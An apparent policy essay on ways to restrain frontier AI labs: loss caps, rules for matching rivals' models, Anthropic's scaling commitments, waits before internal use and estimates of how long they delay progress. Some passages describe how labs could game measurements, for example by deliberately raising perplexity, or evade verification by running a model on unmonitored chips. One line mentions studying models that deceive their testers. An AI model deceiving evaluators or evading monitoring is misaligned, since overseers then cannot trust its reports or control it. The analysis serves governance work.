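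The lab could then apply as much reinforcement learning as it liked to its permitted base model, let the model reason for longer, and connect it to better tools. It could also stop a pretraining run just above the limit, declare the base model finished, and continue training it on text under the name of post-training. To prevent this, the rule would have to define the base model by the kind of training it has had, or require a new measurement after any large amount of further training on text.

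Cheating would not take much skill. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to something that happens, but it can be highly capable in every other way. A lab could cheat more subtly by lowering the probability of every correct token by 5%. That adds −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, to the loss, so a model with a true loss of 0.68 would appear to have a loss of 0.73 and comply with a minimum of 0.70. The model would still rank the likely next tokens in almost the same order, and post-training could undo the damage.

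Commenters on Davidmanheim's post disagreed about how serious this problem is. Zach Stein-Perlman thought it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely affecting the capabilities that matter. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures are easier to game, but agreed that a lab could sabotage its score on a known dataset. A judge with access to the weights could make sabotage harder by testing on secret text and by training the model a little more before the test to see whether the loss drops suspiciously fast.

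Access to the weights would not help with research that a lab saves for later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes Anthropic's concern that labs could spend the time under a cap finding better ways to train. When the limit rose, they could apply all those improvements at once and go well past the level they would otherwise have reached gradually. Stein-Perlman made a similar point and preferred caps on compute or delays in deployment.

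Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" could allow a second limit, on the finished model. A judge could check the base model's loss before reinforcement learning begins, then test the model's capabilities afterwards against a limit the labs would also have to agree on. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have trained o3's base model without permission but would have needed permission to continue training once o3's index score passed the second limit.

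## Matching rivals' released models without exceeding them

For a limit on pretraining loss, or on any other fixed scale, somebody has to choose a number. A lab can avoid choosing one by promising to stay level with its competitors. When it releases a model, the model may equal but not exceed the best one that rivals have already made available. The second-best policy that Gwern remembered Amodei describing in 2022 was close to this. As a test, the lab may release a model at time t only if:

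M(model) ≤ R(t) + d

R(t) is the highest score among rivals' models available at time t, and the strict version of the rule sets the margin d to zero. The rule doesn't require anyone to decide what level of ability is dangerous, but it allows the lab to release a dangerous model as soon as a rival has released an equally capable one.

### Which rival models count

The date of a release can be unclear. Epoch AI's table of index scores dates Claude 3 Opus to 29 February 2024, four days before Anthropic launched it. The same table labels one version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro "Mar 2025" but dates it to 9 April. The best date to use is probably the first day ordinary customers can use the model, since anyone can check that date.

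R(t) normally only rises, so a lab that passes the test when it schedules a launch should still pass on launch day. But rivals' models can become unavailable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. A competitor about to launch an equally strong model would have needed to know whether those models still counted toward R(t).

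Limited previews are harder to classify. Anthropic at first restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considered several release cycles better than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. If previews count towards R(t), Anthropic's caution would have allowed OpenAI to release an equally strong model to everybody without exceeding R(t). It seems better to compare public launches only with other public launches, and previews with other previews.

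A model that a rival has only announced should not count. Epoch's table includes some models that developers described in papers but never released. One of them, Google's GLaM, scored 109.0 in December 2021. At the end of January 2022, the best model that outsiders could use was OpenAI's InstructGPT, at 104.6. A lab that used GLaM as its baseline could then have released a model more than four points ahead of any available model and still described it as matching a rival's.

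Open-weight models are available by any reasonable definition, because anyone can download them. Leaving them out of the baseline can greatly change how far a new model exceeds it. OpenAI's o3-mini, released on 31 January 2025, scored 141.0. The best rival model was DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released eleven days earlier, which scored 139.3. Without it, the baseline would have been a Google model at 135.9, and OpenAI's excess would have gone from under 2 points to about 5. Users can also keep training a model they have downloaded, so R(t) may rise without any launch.

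The rule also works badly when two labs launch within days of each other. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was 2.8 points ahead of the best rival model when it came out on 13 November 2025. Five days later Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 3.7 points higher than GPT-5.1. OpenAI could have followed the strict rule by waiting less than a week, but only if it had known Google's plans.

A judge could deal with this by ignoring any rival launch from the previous two weeks. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out within about a week of each other in November 2026, so the judge would have compared Astra with the older Fable 5.1, which Astra beat by about 8 points. Both labs, not just Anthropic, would then have broken the rule. The drawback is that a lab honestly trying only to match a rival's model would have to wait two weeks after the rival's launch to release its own.

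### How often the lead changed

Epoch's table runs to December 2025, so one can apply the rule to a full year of launches. The scores come from a single edition of the index, and someone judging a model on its launch day would have had slightly different scores.

| Launch in 2025 | Score | Best rival model then available | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February | 141.63 | o1, 142.28 | −0.65 |
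| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9 April | 144.03 | o1, 142.28 | +1.75 |
| o3, 16 April | 146.76 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 144.03 | +2.73 |
| Claude Opus 4, 22 May | 143.06 | o3, 146.76 | −3.70 |
| o3-pro, 10 June | 148.75 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 144.03 | +4.72 |
| GPT-5, 7 August | 150.00 | Grok 4, 147.42 | +2.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September | 146.42 | GPT-5, 150.00 | −3.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November | 153.99 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.33 | +3.66 |
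| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November | 149.93 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.99 | −4.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 17 December | 152.88 | GPT-5.2, 152.03 | +0.85 |

First place passed from OpenAI to Google on 9 April, back to OpenAI a week later, and to Google again on 18 November. The confidence intervals of the old and new leaders overlapped each time, so a cautious judge might have doubted all three changes.

Anthropic would have kept the strict rule at every launch that year. By this measure, the critic was wrong to write in late 2025 that its releases routinely pushed the frontier, though an overall index can hide a lead in one field, such as software. But by August 2026, Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic probably had the most capable models in the world. On Epoch's index, however, OpenAI led in the autumn, and Fable 5.2 then held sole first place for at most eight days.

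Gemini 3 Flash shows a flaw in the rule. The strict rule would have forbidden its release because it beat every rival's model, but the release didn't move the public frontier, since Google's stronger Gemini 3 Pro had already been on sale for a month. An exception for models no stronger than the lab's best released model would fix this, but a lab that had broken the rule once could then keep releasing models at the level it had reached.

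### Small steps

Suppose a promise forbids only a "meaningful" lead, as in Moskovitz's account, and everyone agrees that 2 points is not meaningful. In early 2026, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* put the interval between model releases at about two months. At that rate, six releases in a year, each 2 points above the best model so far, would add 12 points without any one of them taking a meaningful lead. At the trend of 14 points a year, 12 points is more than ten months of progress.

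Something close to this happened in 2025. The highest score on Epoch's index rose by 11.7 points between January and December, in six steps that averaged just under 2 points. Four of the steps were smaller than 2 points. If each lab had promised not to raise the record by more than 3 points at a time, only the release of Gemini 3 Pro would have broken the promise.

A lab cannot keep raising the record this way alone if the rule compares it only with rivals. Its second step would put it 4 points ahead of them, and the judge would object. The steps add up if the baseline also includes the lab's own last model, or if a rival matches each step. A promise that allows any margin should therefore also limit how far the lab may raise the record in a year. OpenAI raised it by 6.3 points in 2025 and Google by 5.4, so both would have exceeded an annual allowance of 2 points.

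### One lab, every lab, or two labs taking turns

The rule's effect depends heavily on who else follows it. In the table, the best public model starts at 150, and any lab that doesn't follow the rule improves at the trend rate.

| Who keeps the rule | Margin | Best public model after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Alder alone, while Birch follows the trend | 0 | 164 |
| Every lab | 0 | 150 |
| Alder and Birch, taking turns every two months | 2 | 162 |

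If only Alder keeps the rule, Birch sets the frontier, so Alder's promise makes a difference only if Alder would otherwise have been ahead. Suppose OpenAI had kept the strict rule in 2025 and every other company had launched the same models on the same days. Customers would have waited 12 weeks longer for a model at o3's level, until xAI released Grok 4, and nearly 15 weeks longer for one at GPT-5's level, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro. If Anthropic had kept the rule instead, there would have been no delay.

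If every lab follows the strict rule, the public frontier stops advancing, because no new model may score higher than the best model already released. This has the effect of a freeze even if no one proposed one, though labs could still improve their unreleased models. A single developer outside the agreement can end the freeze. If it releases a model that scores 155, the other labs may release models that score up to 155 too.

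In the last case, Alder releases a model that scores 152, Birch responds with one that scores 154, and they continue in turn until Birch reaches 162 at the end of the year. Neither lab is ever more than 2 points ahead. Measurement error can have the same effect under a strict rule, because if the judge treats scores within a point of each other as equal, the two labs can still climb a point at a time.

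Matching can also pressure a leader that would prefer to go slowly. If Alder has a stronger model in reserve, it can match each of Birch's launches within days. Birch then gets almost no time as the only seller of its best model, and the obvious way to regain an advantage is to launch again.

On the other hand, Birch has less to fear from pausing. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's unilateral pause as an opportunity. A follower bound by the matching rule could catch up with Birch during a pause but could not overtake it. That should reassure Birch if it believes the follower's promise and cares mainly about staying in front, but less so if it needs the revenue from having a better product.

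### Anthropic's commitment for when it leads

An appendix to Anthropic's current safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), contains almost the reverse of a matching rule. The company may take the lead, but it accepts a stricter duty while it leads. The duty applies if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It must then have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and it will delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

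Being ahead is therefore not enough to trigger the commitment. A highly capable model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or one that accompanies a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because of automated research. In August 2026 Anthropic said its models did not yet meet this threshold, according to a news report on Webull, a stock-trading platform. So the commitment did not apply, even though Anthropic probably had the best models on sale and was using a better one internally, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported.

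Anthropic does not define "significant" or "soon", and it names no index. The baseline is what competitors are about to develop, which is mostly secret, and the company admits that it will often lack the information to know whether the commitment applies. The duty begins only if Anthropic has clear evidence, but it ends once Anthropic stops believing that its lead is significant. Uncertainty about rivals therefore leaves the company free to go ahead in both cases.

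Anthropic also decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and it has revised the definition twice since February. However, if it considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by the risk that other developers create anyway, it must publish what it knows about how its models compare with other developers'. If that argument plays a major role, the decision also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission.

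Anthropic's judgment on such questions is open to dispute. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR reviewed the argument, with access to some unpublished material, and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion. By August, Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

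Anthropic ties its duties to its position because of a collective action problem. If it paused while others continued, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Kaplan told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, described the commitments on competitors as an attempt to signal intentions, because Anthropic knows little about its rivals' safeguards or the models they are still training. A firmer promise could force it into a very costly pause that nobody thought was a good idea.

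Critics answered that this leaves out the most important case. Mowshowitz pointed out that the policy contains no commitment for a close race against a strong competitor with worse safety measures, which he called the most likely situation. Anthropic promises to match its rivals' safety if all those near the threshold can make strong safety arguments, but the promise no longer applies if even one of them can't. In cases the policy doesn't cover, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. One commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that a cautious developer stops being cautious if it speeds up to keep pace with a reckless rival.

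Another commenter had spent years asking Anthropic employees about the company's supposed promise not to advance capabilities. The commenter said nearly all of them had contrasted any such vague promise with the Responsible Scaling Policy, which they called an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to, but that policy then changed too. Karnofsky replied to similar complaints that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what.

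Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, take a more favourable view of the change. They note that the older versions already allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. By default, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and weaken them only if rivals fell short, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and adds more only if rivals do the same or it has a clear lead. They prefer an honest statement of this to a pledge the company would probably not have kept. But they think it could have promised more without conditions, such as board approval before it deploys any model above a certain level.

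That suggestion answers the collective action argument well. The argument justifies not promising a long pause, but it doesn't justify promising so little in a close race. Recent leads make the gap more serious. Google led for a week in April 2025, and Fable 5.2 led alone for about as long. Neither company could have done much extra safety work in that time without giving up its lead. OpenAI's seven-month lead would have been long enough, but nobody knew at the start how long it would last.

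## Models that are trained but not released

A lab whose released models only match its rivals' may have a much stronger unreleased one. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic adopted a limit on its internal use of new models. Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research on more capable models. The limit applies even if nobody outside Anthropic ever uses the model.

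### From training to public release

A restraint condition can apply at the end of training, at the first use inside the lab, when selected partners get access, or at public release. These events usually happen in that order, but a lab can stop after any of them.

Once a model is trained, someone can steal its weights and have the same model as the lab without paying for the research. The AI Futures Project argued that slower development in the United States would also slow China, partly because Chinese companies would have worse models and algorithms to steal. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic will not start pretraining its next models until January, at least six weeks later than planned, to align them better and protect their weights. Parekh (2026) adds in *AI* that Anthropic now keeps its most sensitive models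 on restricted computing clusters.

A lab can use a strong model to help build a stronger one without releasing it, creating a feedback loop known as recursive self-improvement. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave this as the main reason AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, but METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, so AI would be making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast.

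In August, Anthropic said that its models did not yet meet its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research. By November it said they did, according to Constantin. Anthropic has promised to slow down while it has a significant lead, and part of the condition for that promise therefore appears to be met. The promise also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

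When partners get access, they gain abilities that other people lack, and they may pass on what they learn. Mythos is the best-known case from 2026. Scientific American reported that Anthropic unveiled the model but declined to release it publicly, saying it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Public release has the widest effects. Rivals can test the model themselves and may lose customers to it, and other developers can try to train their own models on its outputs.

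Rivals can also learn from hints at any stage. One commenter on Anthropic's early strategy suspected that word of a private Claude demonstration had helped prompt OpenAI to build ChatGPT. Labs now give some hints deliberately. OpenAI has published a chart of pretraining loss that includes an unreleased model that predicts code better than OpenAI's best product, and Anthropic has described a stronger internal model that it calls Model 2. Competitors who read about these models learn that the next step is possible before spending money on it.

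A lab can also build a lead by keeping its best model private and continuing to improve it. The public sees no change until a rival gets close, and the lab can then release a much more capable model. A condition that applies only at release would not be triggered until customers got the model, after the lab had had months to use it.

### The case for counting only releases

Outsiders know when a model is released and can test it, but they usually have to take the lab's word for what it has trained. An unreleased model also puts less pressure on rivals, who have no new product to respond to, and customers can't misuse it because they don't have access to it. Moskovitz and Gwern both remembered Amodei's early assurances as limits on what Anthropic would launch, not on what it would train.

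Safety research is another reason not to forbid training. Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act as coherent agents or to deceive people in serious ways. He described current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. If he is right, a lab that is forbidden to train a strong model loses much of what it could have learned from studying one.

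But this argument supports only training strong models, not using them to build stronger ones. A lab could train a model, study how it deceives its testers and improve the safeguards around it without using it for capabilities research. The line between these uses would be hard to enforce, but restricting internal use could preserve most of the safety benefit that would be lost under a ban on training.

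A condition that covers only releases also has an awkward result when a lab becomes more cautious about releasing models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models until it improves its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse. During the pause, Anthropic can't break a promise that covers only public releases, however strong its internal models become. If every leading lab did the same, the private frontier would keep advancing while the public one stayed where it was.

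The same problem arises with the Mythos preview, which Mowshowitz considered several release cycles better than its predecessor. A test triggered by public release would not have counted it as an advance, but a test triggered by any outsider's first access would have. A lab might object that the second test discourages it from giving security teams early access to a model that can find flaws in their software. The test could exempt partners who use the model only for defence, but someone would then have to check how they use it.

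Outsiders also have reason to be careful about what labs say about unreleased models. Scientific American asked Anthropic about criticism that it had overstated what its systems could do, and got no answer. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the company's call for an industry slowdown was genuine. A lab that wants to impress investors can exaggerate what an unreleased model can do, and a lab that has to satisfy a restraint condition can understate it. Anyone assessing the lab's claims would need access to the model to detect either.

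The argument for counting only releases has weakened since 2022. When models contributed little to AI research, a lab that kept one private had few ways to speed up the field with it. Even the low end of METR's estimate implies that private use now matters. I don't take the 1.7 figure as precise, but a speed-up of roughly that size is too large to leave out of a condition on acceleration.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

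Amodei's commitment restricts private use only during the 14-day wait. In that time, Anthropic will not use the new model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", according to the passage reproduced in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). It may still use the model for safety and security work. Amodei presented the wait as an experiment and a small first step, and said it might get longer.

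The passage does not define "advances the frontier of capabilities". It gives no measure of capability and no minimum improvement that would count as an advance. "The frontier" could mean the best public model, the best model at any lab, or Anthropic's own best model.

The result depends on which reading Anthropic uses. Suppose its best model and the best public model from any rival both score 174 on a composite index, and OpenAI has a private model at 180. Anthropic then trains a model that scores 178. It would have to wait to start capabilities research if the frontier means its own best model or the best public model, but could start immediately if the frontier means the best model in existence.

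The best baseline for this purpose is the strongest model Anthropic already uses for research, because the feedback loop speeds up when researchers replace that model with a better one. A secret OpenAI model doesn't affect how fast Anthropic's researchers work, and Anthropic would rarely know its score. Under this baseline, a lab that trails its rivals would also have to wait, which is reasonable if the aim is to slow automated research and not to punish the leading lab.

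"After training" is ambiguous too. Developers save versions of the weights, known as checkpoints, throughout training. If the 14 days start when pretraining ends, they may end while post-training is still making the model useful. If they start when all training ends, researchers may already have spent weeks using an earlier checkpoint that was nearly as good.

It is also unclear which research counts. Amodei notes that AI companies have for years used models to write data-filtering code and to make their chips' calculations more efficient. He calls such work mundane, but it also helps to build the next model. The passage does not specify whether a new model may do it during the wait. Some safety research is equally hard to classify, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

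The passage also doesn't say who decides which models have to wait, so by default Anthropic does. The company has committed to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Amodei says it has since begun working with them. Their role includes verifying that Anthropic keeps its commitments. They could check whether a team used a model on the ninth day, but without a definition of advancing the frontier, they would have no fixed standard for deciding whether the wait applied to that model.

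*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), published nearly three weeks earlier, fills most of these gaps. Under its proposed rule, a developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights. For the next X days, the developer may use that checkpoint inside the company only for safety testing. X would start at 10 and might rise to 90, because some problems in stronger models take longer to find.

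The rule applies to a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A minimum capability level keeps harmless models exempt. Developers are penalized for wrongly claiming that a family is exempt. In an emergency, the auditor can let the developer use one named checkpoint early, for instance to stop a model that is already causing damage.

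Developers could keep training a checkpoint during its wait. annawang considered blocking further training as well, but thought that developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. They would also save up better algorithms during the wait, as they might under a cap on pretraining loss. "Substantially more capable" still needs a numerical threshold, but the baseline is clear and the auditor knows exactly when the wait began.

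### A legal wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer wait on every company at or near the frontier, starting at perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could increase it substantially. During the wait, nobody could use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. The purpose is to separate the routine help that AI already gives researchers from full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

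| Part of the rule | Anthropic's commitment | Amodei's legal proposal | annawang's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that advance "the frontier of capabilities" | Frontier models with "significantly greater" capabilities | Families substantially better than the last model to complete its wait |
| Length | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first | 10 days at first, perhaps rising to 90 |
| Start of the clock | After training | After training | When the developer files a checkpoint's hash |
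| Forbidden use | Capabilities research | Improving future frontier models | Any internal use except safety testing |
| Outside check | Embedded evaluators, with no definition to apply | An agency that can lengthen the wait | An auditor who receives the hash |

Like Anthropic's commitment, the legal proposal leaves its main comparison undefined, because it gives no baseline or margin for "significantly greater". But its wording appears to cover use by anyone, while Anthropic's commitment covers only Anthropic's own research. This difference matters if a lab sells access to a new model during the wait, because a rule that restricts only the developer would let a rival use the model for research that the developer is not yet allowed to do.

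elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, distinguish between rules that cover only internal use and uniform rules that cover external use as well. They also separate a lag from a freeze. Under a lag, a lab must do its research with models of a certain age, or with models no stronger than the ones it had at that time. Under a freeze, it may never use a model above a chosen capability level for this research. A lag therefore has a baseline that rises as the lab trains better models, while a freeze has a fixed one.

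Besides the legal wait, Amodei proposes requiring companies to assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally. The government could block training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the AI Futures Project supports giving the government that power. It expects disputes over individual decisions because the science of risk assessment is still weak, but prefers government control to trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

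Current law is much less demanding, and neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act makes a developer wait before using a new model for research. SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to explain in their published frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks. The AI Act mainly concerns models that a developer places on the market. Its recitals exclude purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

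Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation has largely stalled. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and may try to pass a bill, though the White House may oppose it. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Under such a law, a state could presumably require a longer wait than Congress does.

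### How much time a wait would buy

In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. Two days after the November essay, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the delay from the proposed waits in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Using the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress, they found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37.

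Neither wait would delay research by close to a year, because the lab keeps working with its best older model, which is only slightly weaker. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a model from 60 days ago is about 2.3 points weaker than the newest one, and a model from 14 days ago is about half a point weaker.

A wait of a given length sets a lab back further when that gap is larger. As an invented example, suppose a lab's older model makes research 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI, and its new model would make it 1.7 times as fast. In a 60-day wait, the lab does as much research as it would in 96 days without AI, instead of 102. With the new model, it could make up the missing six days' worth in about three and a half days. Now suppose AI later becomes much better at research, so that the older model makes it 5 times as fast and the new one would make it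 10 times as fast. In the same wait, the lab does 300 days' worth instead of 600, and making up the difference takes 30 days even with the new model.

The total delay can exceed 60 days because the wait applies again to each new model, and delaying one model also delays the models it helps to build. Häggström made a simpler calculation for the 14-day rule. If Claude goes through six more generations between the start of full recursive self-improvement and the point where nobody can stop it, the six waits add up to 84 days. Häggström intended this as a generous estimate, since it assumes no progress happens during the waits. Gould and Bostock's 37 days is less than half as long.

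The AI Futures Project published its estimates a day before theirs. It used two milestones: a superhuman AI researcher, which can fully automate AI research, and a later system that can automate nearly all white-collar work. The table includes these estimates and the project's earlier figure for a limit on research compute.

| Measure | Estimated by | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
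| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
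| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | Larsen and Dean | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but both rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they are not independent. Lifland gives medians from wide distributions and calls the uncertainty high. For the legal proposal, Lifland assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. A lab that applied the wait only to models it considered significantly better would lose less time.

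The length of the delay also depends on how quickly AI gets better at research. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant of the AI Futures model built around research taste, the judgment used to choose experiments and interpret results. In the original model, research taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin assumed that one part of it, recognising whether a measured gain has real value, improves by only 0.5 standard deviations over the same amount of progress, because such judgments are hard to check and therefore hard to train.

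That change delays the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029. Both versions also assume that compute grows by about 180% a year regardless of AI progress. It isn't obvious how slower gains in research taste would affect the value of a waiting period. Each wait would slow progress less, because the new model would be a smaller improvement on the old one, but there would probably be more waits before the milestone. A figure like 126 days is best read as the result for one fast scenario.

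Lifland projects that the six-week pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, because a company can lose six weeks to a competitor without much slowing the arrival of dangerous AI, especially if its own research continues and the competitor doesn't stop.

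### Whether one lab should wait longer

Häggström finds a 14-day wait wholly inadequate and criticizes Amodei for proposing a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days without adopting it at Anthropic. Häggström argues that a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. Amodei answers that Anthropic could lose the lead if it waits too long, and with it some influence over other companies' safety practices.

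The modelling makes that answer less convincing for now. If a 60-day wait currently sets research back by only a few days, Anthropic could probably adopt one without falling far behind. The wait would cause a serious setback only once new models made research dramatically faster, which is also when waiting would do the most good. A promise to wait 60 days now and review the policy later would therefore set Anthropic back by much less than 60 days, though it would also achieve less.

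Mowshowitz questions whether Anthropic needs the lead. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can encourage better practices without being in front, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to raise safety standards, and so pushes other companies both to race and to raise their standards. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so more racing in return for higher standards looks like a poor exchange to him. Someone who thinks Anthropic's standards are nearly good enough would judge it differently.

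The AI Futures Project likes waiting periods but wants longer ones, and it does not think a domestic slowdown can make the risk very small. In Lifland's response, the project calls for an immediate pause in AI research and development and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Among domestic measures, it favours a cap on research compute. elifland and romeo rate caps as similar to or slightly better than lags and freezes, and would ideally combine them. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag or freeze matters more in the long run. Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, prefers blocking internal deployment.

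Even a 14-day wait is hard to verify without knowing what a lab's computers are doing. A company could keep its new model out of the research tools that evaluators monitor and run it on unmonitored chips. For this reason, Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a rule delaying internal deployment needs audited reports on how the company uses its compute, even if the rule never mentions compute.

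## Leading in one capability category

Amodei's 14-day wait applies to any model that advances "the frontier of capabilities", as if capability were a single quantity. But models are better in some fields than others, so a model with a tiny lead on a composite index can have a large lead in one field. In July 2026 The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that tracks benchmark records, listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the new leader on Epoch's capabilities index by 0.6 points, a lead OpenAI could fairly have called negligible. The same issue listed it as ahead by 10.7 points on a puzzle-game benchmark and by 13.9 points on a biology benchmark, and the biology lead was too large to dismiss in the same way.

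### Three tests for a list of scores

One alternative is to give each model a list of scores, one per category, and to write the restraint condition in terms of the whole list. At least three tests are then possible:

- **Best on average:** the model's mean score is higher than any rival's mean.
- **Best in any category:** in at least one category, the model beats the best rival score.
- **Better in one, no worse in the rest:** the model beats the best rival score somewhere and at least equals it everywhere else.

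Suppose Alder has two rivals, Birch and Cedar, and models are scored in three categories on the same scale. Birch's model scores 80 for software, 50 for computer use and 50 for AI research. Cedar's scores 50, 80 and 50. Both models average 60, and the best rival scores in the three categories are 80, 80 and 50. The table applies the tests to four models that Alder might build.

| Alder's model | Software, computer use, research | Mean | Best on average? | Best in any category? | Better in one, no worse in the rest? |
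|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 70, 70, 49 | 63.0 | Yes | No | No |
| Research specialist | 40, 40, 65 | 48.3 | No | Yes | No |
| Birch's model with better research | 80, 50, 55 | 61.7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strong all-rounder | 80, 80, 55 | 71.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The generalist has the highest average but isn't the best in any category. The third model is at least as good as Birch's model in every category, but it fails the last test because Cedar's model is far better at using a computer.

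A promise based on the second test is very hard to keep. If three labs are equally likely to lead in each of ten categories, and the categories are independent, the chance that a given lab leads in none is (2/3)^10, or less than 2%. Requiring a minimum margin would help, since many of those leads would be small. A promise based on the third test is far too easy to keep. Alder could beat everyone by 30 points in two categories, leave its model one point behind in the other, and truthfully report that it had not advanced the frontier.

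The second test is the right one for a few dangerous abilities, even though it is hard to keep to, because each of them could cause a disaster by itself. A model that can break into power stations is just as dangerous if it is bad at chemistry. The average makes sense if the worry is about general-purpose systems replacing people or setting the pace of the industry.

### Agentic autonomy and the time horizon

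Agentic autonomy is a model's ability to work through a long task by itself, using tools and correcting its own mistakes. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes about eight hours.

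METR found these lengths by timing people. Its staff did the shortest tasks, and it hired professionals with about five years' experience for most of the others, paying bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For 21 of the tasks, METR had no usable human time, so researchers estimated one.

Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its results:

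P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the length of the task and σ is the same logistic curve that Epoch's index uses. The fit gives each model its own h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. A larger β means the predicted chance of success falls faster as tasks get longer.

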